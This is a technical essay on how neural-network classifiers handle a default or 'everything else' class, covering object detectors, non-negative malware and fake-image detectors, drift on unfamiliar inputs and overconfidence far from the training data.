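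This resembles the same default rule, except that the threshold depends on the pair of names. The network can raise the threshold when the text suggests that two people are unconnected, which amounts to positive evidence for "no relation". ATLOP therefore restores to the default class much of what the 2015 design removed. The benefit may depend on the rest of the system. *GLiDRE* (2025) adapted the learned threshold to another relation extractor and reports a negative result. The best fixed threshold for that system was always close to a probability of 0.5, so a variable threshold may have been of little use.

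### A missing vector is not a missing signal

A network can use evidence for a class that has no vector of its own. As noted earlier, any class of a softmax classifier can serve as the reference, so a classifier with a background vector has an exact equivalent without one. Suppose the classes are terrier, spaniel and background, and a neuron that detects kitchen appliances has output weights of 0, 0 and 3. In the equivalent network, the weights are −3, −3 and 0. An appliance still makes background more likely, because it lowers the scores of both breeds.

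The relation network is also equivalent to one that gives Other a fixed score of 0, since it answers Other when all its scores are negative. Omitting the vector for Other didn't limit which answers the network could give, so it must have improved F1 by changing the weights learned in training.

A post by the company Hive proposes a closely related design for telling nine breeds of dog from any other image. The background class has no weights from any neuron, and the only thing it learns is a constant score. Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2020), in *Background Splitting*, describe a version in which even the constant is fixed in advance, and credit the idea to earlier work by Matan and colleagues. If $f$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the probability of background is

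$$p_0 = \frac{e^{b_0}}{e^{b_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{w_i \cdot f + b_i}},$$

where $b_0$ is the constant and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of the *i*-th of *N* other classes. Fixing $b_0$ costs nothing, because the other biases can adjust to it.

They chose this design because softmax training encourages examples of a class to have similar features, which makes little sense for a large and varied class. They tested it on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals in 5,089 categories. They kept the labels of a few categories and merged the rest into background. When they kept 100 categories, background made up 98.3% of the images.

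The rest of the method instead makes the network learn features that distinguish groups within the background. A second output layer, attached to the same activations, has to sort every training image into one of 1,000 everyday categories, using labels predicted by an existing classifier. This splits the background into groups, the largest of which holds at most 4.5% of the images. When only one category kept its label, the full method raised mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the right images above the wrong ones, from 10.6 to 52.9. That gain can't be attributed to the fixed constant alone.

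The last hidden layer of this network therefore has many features for different kinds of background, which could have negative weights into the labelled categories. Someone who knew only that background has a constant score might choose the constant-default reading, even though the network could be using plenty of evidence for background.

### Background in object detection

An object detector examines thousands of candidate boxes in a picture and classifies each one by the object it contains, if any. Nearly all of the boxes contain only background, so how the detector treats background matters a great deal.

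*Fast R-CNN* (2015) uses a softmax over the object classes plus what it calls a catch-all background class, which has its own learned weights. According to *Balanced Classification* (2023), its successor Faster R-CNN has the same kind of output. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, took the other approach in a detector called RetinaNet. Each object class has a separate output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability:

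$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

There is no background class. When a box contains only background, the correct value for every output is 0.

RetinaNet considers about 100,000 boxes per image, and background boxes can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1. If every output starts at *z* = 0, every probability starts at 0.5 and the detector finds every kind of object everywhere. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each output an initial bias of

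$$b = -\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the desired starting probability. For $\pi = 0.01$, the bias is −log 99, or about −4.6. Because the initial weights are small, each output starts close to that bias, and *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?* (2019) notes that the starting probability is then about $\pi$ for every training example.

This helps because it reduces background's share of the loss. Suppose one output scores 1,000 background boxes and one box with the right object. At a probability of 0.5, each box has a loss of 0.69, so background contributes 1,000 times as much loss as the object. At 0.01, each background box has a loss of 0.01 and the object has a loss of 4.6, so background contributes 10 in total, about twice as much as the object. The first attempt to train RetinaNet, with an ordinary loss and without the bias, failed quickly. Adding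 the bias let the detector reach an average precision of 30.2 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark.

At the start of training, RetinaNet is thus almost a pure constant default, with only the bias favouring background. How much evidence it takes to overcome the bias depends on the cutoff. RetinaNet discards predictions with a probability below 0.05, which corresponds to *z* = −2.9, so it keeps a prediction if the evidence adds about 1.7 to the bias. Reaching a probability of 0.5 would take 4.6. But training can change the bias, and the weights can have either sign, so a trained RetinaNet may well contain neurons that detect sky or grass and lower every object's score.

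RetinaNet's best result with a standard backbone was an average precision of 39.1, compared with 36.2 for a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone. The difference doesn't measure the effect of removing the background class, because RetinaNet also had a new loss and a different overall design. The new loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, added 2.9 points in a separate comparison.

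*Equalization Loss v2* (2020) isolates the effect of the output layer better. It compares one sigmoid output per class with two outputs per class, one for the class and one for "others". The pairs were more accurate in one setting, and the paper argues that competition from "others" reduces false detections. However, a softmax over two outputs is equivalent to a single sigmoid output, so the advantage must come from training, as with the relation network.

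Later detectors have not settled on either approach. *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation* (2020) says that most detectors still had an explicit background class, but it uses a separate branch to distinguish objects from background, because every object class is rare compared with background. *Equalization Loss v2* adds a similar branch to its sigmoid outputs. According to *Balanced Classification*, this branch treats background boxes as the positive examples, so the network again has a part that detects background.

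The question has come up again with detectors that must find kinds of object not labelled in their training data. They compare each box with a vector for each class, usually derived from the class's name, and many use a single vector for background. *Zero-Shot Object Detection* (2018) argues that no single vector can represent content as varied as background, and that the detector may label new kinds of object as background. *Learning to Prompt for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision-Language Model* (2022) makes the first objection too.

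The measured differences are small. In *Frustratingly Simple but Effective Zero-shot Detection and Segmentation* (2023), a learned background vector gave a mean average precision of 13.9 on unseen classes, against 13.6 for a fixed one. In *Learning Background Prompts to Discover Implicit Knowledge for Open Vocabulary Object Detection* (2024), a learned vector scored 35.8 on new classes, and the 2022 paper's alternative, which has no explicit background vector, scored 36.4. The 2024 paper's own method does better by estimating which kinds of object the background contains. *Boosting Open-Vocabulary Object Detection by Handling Background Samples* (2024) calls a single fixed vector the mainstream choice and replaces it with a representation computed from each scene. Both 2024 methods give background more features of its own.

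### Malware detectors that count only evidence of malice

To force a pure default, a designer also has to forbid negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for software that separates malicious files from benign ones. In the simplest case, *x* lists which features a file has, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the detector calls the file malicious when

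$$w \cdot x + b \ge 0, \qquad w_i \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

As in a ReLU layer with no negative weight differences, *b* must be negative for the detector to classify any file as benign, so it classifies a file with no listed features as benign by default. Training pushes the weights of features typical of benign files to zero. Those features still help to set *b*, but they don't affect how the detector classifies a new file.

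The constraint is meant to make malware detectors harder to evade. An attacker can easily add harmless material to a malicious program but can't easily remove the malicious parts. An ordinary detector counts harmless material as evidence for "benign", so enough of it can outweigh the evidence from the malicious parts. Under the constraint, adding material can't lower the program's malware score.

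In tests by Fleshman and colleagues, adding material to malware almost always got it past the ordinary detectors but almost never past the constrained ones. The few exceptions occurred because one network had learned to treat the padding after short files as slight evidence that a file was malicious. Adding words to spam never helped it evade the constrained spam filters.

Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 percentage points on ordinary files, and by about 6 and 14 points on two collections of email. One malware network caught 89% of malicious files, down from 97%, while the share of its alarms that were correct hardly changed. We would expect this when benign is the default class, because some malicious files contain too little evidence of malice to overcome the bias, and the detector can no longer identify them by their lack of benign traits.

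The non-negativity constraint works only if the network has a single output for malice. With two outputs and a softmax, the weights can be made non-negative by adding the same amount to both of a neuron's output weights, which doesn't change the network's answers. Fleshman and colleagues cite a general proof that a non-negative softmax network has an unconstrained equivalent, so they use a sigmoid instead.

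If only the last layer's weights are non-negative, a feature of benign files can still suppress a malware neuron through a negative weight in an earlier layer. *Mal2GCN* (2021) describes a malware detector made of two networks in sequence. Constraining either network alone left the detector vulnerable to added benign code, while constraining both made it fully robust to it. Suppression in the earlier layers would explain this, but the paper measured only the detector's answers, so it doesn't show this directly. *Mal2GCN* also reports that other studies found ways to fool the 2018 network with added material, so that network's protection was weaker in practice than the theory suggested.

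### Image detectors that count only traces of generation

In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) applied a similar constraint to detectors of AI-generated images, with "fake" as class 1 and "real" as class 0. They argue that a detector should call an image fake only if it contains traces of a generator, because the traits it associates with real photographs are often accidents of the training data.

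In one such accident, many of the real training photographs had been compressed with WEBP, an image format, and the fakes had not. Detectors learned to use signs of WEBP compression as evidence that a photograph was real, so they classified fake images compressed the same way as real.

The detectors end in a ReLU layer and a single output. If $h_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, the output before the sigmoid is

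$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i h_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i h_i + b.$$

The first sum is evidence for "fake" and the second is evidence for "real". To remove the second sum, Rajan and Lee kept the earlier layers of a trained detector and retrained the last one from scratch, setting any negative weight to zero after each training step.

They did this to two detectors from earlier work, both based on ResNet-50 and trained on photographs from COCO and LSUN. For the Corvi detector, the fakes came from a latent diffusion model, which generates images in a compressed form and then decodes them. For the Rajan detector, the fakes were the real photographs passed through that model's encoder and decoder. The test set had 6,000 real images and about 3,000 fakes from each of nine generators or families of generators.

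The table shows average precision, which is 100 when every fake scores higher than every real image. The last row is a separate test on 300 real photographs in which a generator had repainted about half of the pixels.

| Fakes | Corvi | Corvi, retrained | Rajan | Rajan, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerstchen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 98.0 |
| aMUSEd | 89.2 | 99.8 | 87.2 | 98.1 |
| FLUX | 57.3 | 99.3 | 80.6 | 90.5 |
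| Partly repainted photographs | 6.1 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 99.7 |

The last row shows the difference between the two designs most clearly. Fakes make up 300 of the 6,300 images there, so random scores would give an average precision of about 4.8, and the original Corvi detector barely beat that. In the original detector, evidence for "real" from the untouched half of each photograph outweighed the traces in the other half. The constraint prevents real material from offsetting those traces.

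FLUX images caused a similar problem. Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 real photographs through FLUX's encoder and decoder, and through those of the older model that Corvi was trained on. The FLUX versions often had more of the traits that Corvi associated with real photographs, probably because FLUX reproduces fine detail better. They also had fewer of the traces it associated with fakes.

The constraint lowered the accuracy of a third detector, trained on an older kind of generator, from nearly 100% to 86.8% on two test sets. The real images in those sets came from a video game and contained patterns that the detector associated with fakes. Average precision stayed at 99.99 on both sets, so the detector still scored nearly every fake above nearly every real image. Accuracy fell because the cutoff between "fake" and "real" was a constant that training had set to suit ordinary photographs, and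 the game images scored high enough to cross it.

Rajan and Lee also tried the constraint while training the whole network, and accuracy on real images fell. They suspect the network learned to treat the absence of real traits as evidence of a fake. For example, suppose *g* measures traces of a generator and *v* measures signs of WEBP compression. The neuron ReLU(*g* − *v*) can have a positive weight into "fake", as the constraint requires, yet compression lowers its activation. This neuron has the same form as the version of neuron C in which another feature supplies the positive potential.

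Retraining only the last layer prevents new neurons of this kind from forming but keeps any that already exist. The retrained Rajan detector handled compressed fakes better than the original but not as well as a detector trained without the compressed photographs, which suggests that it kept some of these neurons. Rajan and Lee attribute the remaining gap to encoded absence, though they did not look for the neurons responsible.

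### What forcing shows about ordinary training

If the last layer of a retrained detector connects ReLU neurons to a single output with no negative weights, only the bias can favour class 0, which matches the observation about the digit classifier. Such detectors work well, so this is a practical way to classify. But the compression result suggests that class 0 features can still act through earlier layers, even when the designer has removed them from the last one.

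The effect of leaving out class 0 features depends on how informative they are. Words typical of ordinary email are informative, and the spam filters lost up to 14 points of accuracy by ignoring them. Signs of WEBP compression are not a reliable guide to whether a photograph is real, and the image detectors mostly improved without them. Leaving out class 0 features suits tasks in which class 0 has no stable traits, or in which an opponent can imitate its traits.

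The comparisons suggest that an unconstrained network would not rely on class 1 evidence alone for these tasks. Forbidding negative weights would have changed little if the original malware, spam and image detectors had already worked that way. It changed a great deal, so ordinary training had also taught them to use evidence for class 0.

The same operation would be a useful check on the digit classifier. If its last hidden layer does end in a ReLU, we could set every negative weight difference to zero, without retraining, and count how many predictions change. None will change if none of the 200 neurons favours class 0. If some images switch from class 0 to class 1, the deleted weights were contributing to class 0 predictions, even if each one looked small on a chart.

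## Where classifiers put inputs unlike their training data

The claim that class 0 is "everything else" is about the classifier's behaviour, so we can test it without examining the network's internals. We give the classifier inputs unlike its training data and count how many it assigns to each class. Detectors of AI-generated images receive such inputs whenever a new generator appears.

### A "real" class that took in new fakes

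In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha, Li and Lee examined a detector that other researchers had trained on 720,000 images. Half were photographs, labeled 0, and half were fakes, labeled 1, from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns by trying to fool a second network that judges its images.

The table gives the detector's accuracy, in percent, on five generators absent from its training data. Each test set had equal numbers of real and fake images.

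| Source of the fakes | Real images | Fake images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6 | 62.9 | 80.8 |
| GauGAN | 99.4 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| LDM | 99.6 | 3.1 | 51.3 |
| Guided | 99.1 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| DALL-E | 99.6 | 4.9 | 52.3 |

The first two are GANs, like ProGAN. LDM and Guided are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, and DALL-E generates pictures from text. The averages for these three are what random guessing would produce, but they come from the detector classifying nearly every image as real.

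Ojha and colleagues describe "real" as a sink class that takes in anything without the traces of a GAN. They plotted the activations of the last hidden layer in two dimensions and found two clusters, one containing the ProGAN fakes and the other mixing the training photographs, a second set of photographs and the diffusion fakes. They attribute this to a repeated pattern that GANs leave in the fine detail of an image and that diffusion fakes lack. Detecting that pattern is enough to lower the training loss, so training does little to make the network learn what photographs have in common.

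This result comes close to "class 0 is everything else", but every image in the test looked more or less like a photograph. A diffusion fake could have been classified as "real" because it activated nothing, or because it contained traits that the network treated as evidence for "real", as Rajan and Lee found with FLUX images. Ojha and colleagues didn't change any neurons, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

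To fix this, they took features from CLIP, a large network that others had trained to match images with captions, and gave each new image the label of the most similar training image. On images from diffusion models and DALL-E, this method was about 26 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier detector. Neither class is a default here, because an image is labeled real only if it is closer to a real example than to any fake one.

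Recent detectors largely avoid the sink on the same benchmark. *Stay-Positive* kept "real" as the default and removed the evidence for it. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% for a detector whose training fakes also came only from ProGAN, against 94.6% for the best earlier method. If the test sets are still balanced, the new detector must catch at least 94.6% of the fakes on average, even if it makes no errors on real images. So two-class training doesn't make a sink inevitable, and whether one forms depends on the features and training method. But the benchmark dates from 2023, and a high score on it doesn't guarantee the same result on newer generators.

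### Drift towards a constant answer

A more general account of unfamiliar inputs comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They observed that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a single answer. It tends to be close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

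where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_i$ is the label of example *i*. For a softmax classifier, this constant answer gives each class its share of the training labels. If 20% of the examples belong to class 1, the constant answer is a probability of 0.2 for class 1, or a logit difference of log(0.2/0.8), about −1.4.

They tested this on eight datasets. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, or trained on product reviews and tested on reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant answer. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three kinds of loss. With one of these losses, the network predicts both a number and its uncertainty.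 The predicted uncertainty grew as inputs became less familiar, which wouldn't happen if outputs simply shrank towards zero.

For one of the eight results, the one on product reviews, Kang and colleagues tested only on reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may account for some of the drift.

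To find the mechanism, Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs, then measured the signal at each layer. Trained weights respond strongly to only a few patterns of activation. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so less of their signal gets through each layer, and the shortfall grows towards the output. The biases stay the same, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal reaching one of the last layers to zero, the network's output was close to the constant answer.

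This resembles the constant-default reading, but their predictions differ when the classes are equal in size, because the best constant answer is then a tie. The detector that Ojha and colleagues examined had equal classes, so drift toward the constant answer would only give diffusion fakes a probability near 50%. It wouldn't explain why about 95% of them were assigned to the same class. In the digit classifier, class 1 is slightly larger, so the constant answer would slightly favour class 1.

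The two accounts can both be true if the signal fades before it reaches the detectors. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, *h* = ReLU(*u* + 0.5), where *u* is the signal from the layer before, and the logit difference is 3*h* − 1.5. The final bias favours class 0, so the network predicts class 0 when *h* is 0. But when the input is weak and *u* fades to zero, the neuron's own bias keeps *h* at 0.5, which makes the logit difference 0 and the classes tie. The network predicts class 0 only when *u* is negative.

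A network's learned bias may also differ from the best constant. Kang and colleagues analyse two-class ReLU networks whose only bias is in the last layer. They label the classes +1 and −1 and show that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples for which the label times the output without the bias is smallest. If these examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the bias approximates the best constant.

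That condition fails if every output neuron favours class 1. The output without the bias is then never negative, so multiplying it by the label −1 gives zero or less for every class 0 example. Class 1 examples need a positive output to overcome a bias towards class 0. The examples that set the bias therefore all belong to class 0, and the bias favours class 0 even if the classes are equal in size. So the theory behind the drift allows a constant default in a balanced dataset.

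### A default by design, and two exceptions

Kang and colleagues also trained networks that could abstain. Choosing the right class earned a reward of 1, choosing a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. The network had to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the constant answer (predicting the average reward for each option, whatever the input) favours abstaining.

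Abstaining earns a reward of 0 whatever the image shows, so the network can predict that reward with a constant. It needs detectors only to raise a class's predicted reward above 0. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier for the same task almost never did. Over the range of noise tested, abstaining served as a default for unfamiliar inputs too, because the designers had chosen the rewards to make it one.

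Some unfamiliar inputs reverse this drift. When Kang and colleagues made small changes to digits, calculated to mislead the classifier, the images produced larger activations than ordinary digits did, and the outputs moved away from the constant answer. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the faces weakened the activations, as expected, but scattering random light and dark pixels over them strengthened the activations and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

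### Weak familiar features

If unfamiliar inputs activate a network's features only weakly, that weak activation can be used to identify them. A common method for finding images of unknown objects relies on this, flagging an image as novel if its largest logit is low. The familiarity hypothesis is that the method works mainly because the features of known objects are missing, not because the network detects anything new.

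The researchers who proposed the hypothesis trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, images of those six activated about ten features above a level of 1, while images of the other four activated about six. For another network, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find which features depended on it, then split each drop in the largest logit among kinds of feature. For the image with the lowest value, features that normally respond to an object and support its class accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of 7.5. Only 1.1 came from encoded absences, which are features that count against the class and are normally quiet when its object is present.

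The hypothesis also predicts mistakes. A familiar object should look novel if something hides it, and blurring known objects did lower the method's success rate at ranking a known image above a novel one from 67% to 54%, which is close to chance. A picture with one known and one unknown object should look familiar, because the known object still activates its features. A new object that closely resembles a known one will activate many of the same features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", because the network often confuses such objects with known ones at high confidence.

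A network can stay confident even when its features are weaker. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network on the ten MNIST digits and tested it on unfamiliar images, including characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The activations that feed the logits had an average magnitude (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unfamiliar inputs. Yet the network gave most of the Devanagari characters a high probability of being some digit.

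Softmax explains how both can be true. With two classes, a logit difference of 12 gives the winning class a probability of 99.999%. A difference a third as large, 4, still gives 98%. The features must shrink much further before the classifier gives the constant answer.

The two ranges of vector length also overlap. In tests on faces, *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) found that networks trained with ordinary softmax produced short activation vectors for background images but for only about half of the unknown people.

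If all of a network's detectors favour class 1, weak activations can't be used to identify an unfamiliar input, because ordinary class 0 inputs also activate the detectors only weakly.

### High confidence far from the data

Some unfamiliar inputs instead produce high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 100% as we like.

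A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. If we keep multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α, it moves along a straight line and must eventually stay in one region. There, the difference between two logits has the form

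$$\alpha\,(v \cdot x) + c,$$

where *v* is the difference between the two classes' weights in that region and *c* is a constant. Unless *v* · *x* happens to be zero, the first term eventually outgrows any constant. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect ordinary networks to meet.

Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, and Hein and colleagues therefore also ran tests. Two columns of the table give the average probability of the most likely class, first on the network's own test images and then on smoothed noise. For the next column, they multiplied the pixel values in images of unsmoothed noise until the network was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the values back to the normal range and counted the images on which confidence still exceeded 95%.

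| Training data | Confidence on own test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median multiplier for 99.9% | Still above 95% after limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Smoothed noise did lower confidence, as Kang and colleagues' account predicts. But the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks stayed far above the confidence of about 10% that the constant answer would have. Noise alone therefore tends to move a network toward that answer but doesn't take it all the way there. The last column shows that networks can be extremely confident even without impossible pixel values.

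Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise and on noise altered to raise confidence. For MNIST, the median multiplier rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, but it stayed finite, as the theorem requires.

Whether an input weakens or strengthens a feature depends on its direction as well as its distance. Suppose a neuron has no bias and 784 incoming weights whose squares sum to 1. An input of length 10 that points in the same direction as the weights gives the neuron a total of 10. An input of the same length in a random direction typically gives a total of about 10/√784, or 0.36, in size, because only a small part of it lies along the weights. That input would have to be 28 times as long to give a total of about 10 in size.

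Blurring, rotation and changes of style tend to weaken features because they remove the patterns the weights respond to. Higher contrast can strengthen whatever response is left. Adversarial changes move the input in a direction chosen to match the weights, and random texture can match them by accident, as it may have done in the age network.

For a two-class network, the theorem doesn't specify which class the network predicts. If the last hidden layer consists of ReLU neurons that all favour class 1, the convexity argument shows that the network eventually assigns an input to class 1 as its signal to any of these neurons grows without limit. So the network can assign weak inputs to class 0 by default and extreme ones to class 1. The fitted digit rule has a similar pattern for bright inputs, assigning noise and white images to class 1.

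### Giving empty space a class

A designer who wants a catch-all class can train one on examples that belong to none of the other classes. Dhamija and colleagues gave a digit network an extra background class and trained that class on handwritten letters. They set a cutoff strict enough that only 1% of Devanagari characters passed as digits. The network with the background class then correctly classified 75.3% of real digits, compared with 7.8% for a network without it.

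The paper's own method did better, at 96.6%, without an extra class. It trains the network to produce an activation vector that is close to zero for letters and large in magnitude for digits. If the logits have no biases, zero activations make all ten digits equally likely, so weak features lead to uncertainty by design and no class is the default.

The choice of training examples matters for both approaches, because a class trained to reject one kind of unfamiliar input may still miss another. Training on letters also helped the network reject photographs, but training on photographs didn't help it reject letters, because photographs are too easy to tell from digits.

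A fixed bias towards class 0 cannot make it a catch-all for extreme inputs, because the other logits can outgrow any constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that does catch such inputs, and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class comes to dominate the original classes as an input moves far from the training data.

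In *Discovering a Zero (Zero-Vector Class of Machine Learning)*, Metta and Radhakrishnan (2025) treat classes as vectors, so that adding two classes corresponds to forming their union, and multiplying a class by a number resembles taking its complement. Every vector space has a zero vector, which leaves any vector unchanged when added to it. They call the class at zero the Metta-Class.

An ordinary classifier only needs a boundary between the classes it has seen, so regions without training data fall on one side or the other. With the Metta-Class, a network can learn one class in isolation, including where its data lie, so an input outside class 1 no longer has to be classified as class 0.

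Metta and Radhakrishnan demonstrate this on MNIST, where they also combine classes by set operations, add new classes over time and generate new data. They also report some results on CIFAR-10 and on features from ImageNet photographs. These results support the idea on small tasks, but they don't establish that a network trained this way would handle all unfamiliar inputs, including the extreme ones in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

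### From a sink to a mechanism

A sink class is evidence for the default rule if the inputs assigned to it don't activate the class 1 detectors. But either a resting vote or a final bias can produce a sink, so the class counts alone don't show which one produced it.

The size of the logit difference is more informative than the predicted class. In a ReLU layer with no neurons for class 0, the lowest possible logit difference is the difference between the class biases, as shown earlier, and every input that activates no detector has this value.

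A resting vote can behave differently on extreme inputs if the network uses a leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative total instead of setting it to zero. If that fraction is a tenth, a total of −2 becomes −0.2 and a total of −200 becomes −20. A class 1 neuron of this kind pushes the output further towards class 0 as its total becomes more negative, so the network can assign an extreme input to class 0 with high confidence.

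This suggests a simple check on the detector that Ojha and colleagues examined. It is a ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer normally can't have negative activations. If the diffusion fakes activate almost no neurons in that layer, their scores should cluster near the final bias. If many scores are well below the bias, some neurons must be pushing them toward "real", so "real" isn't purely a default.
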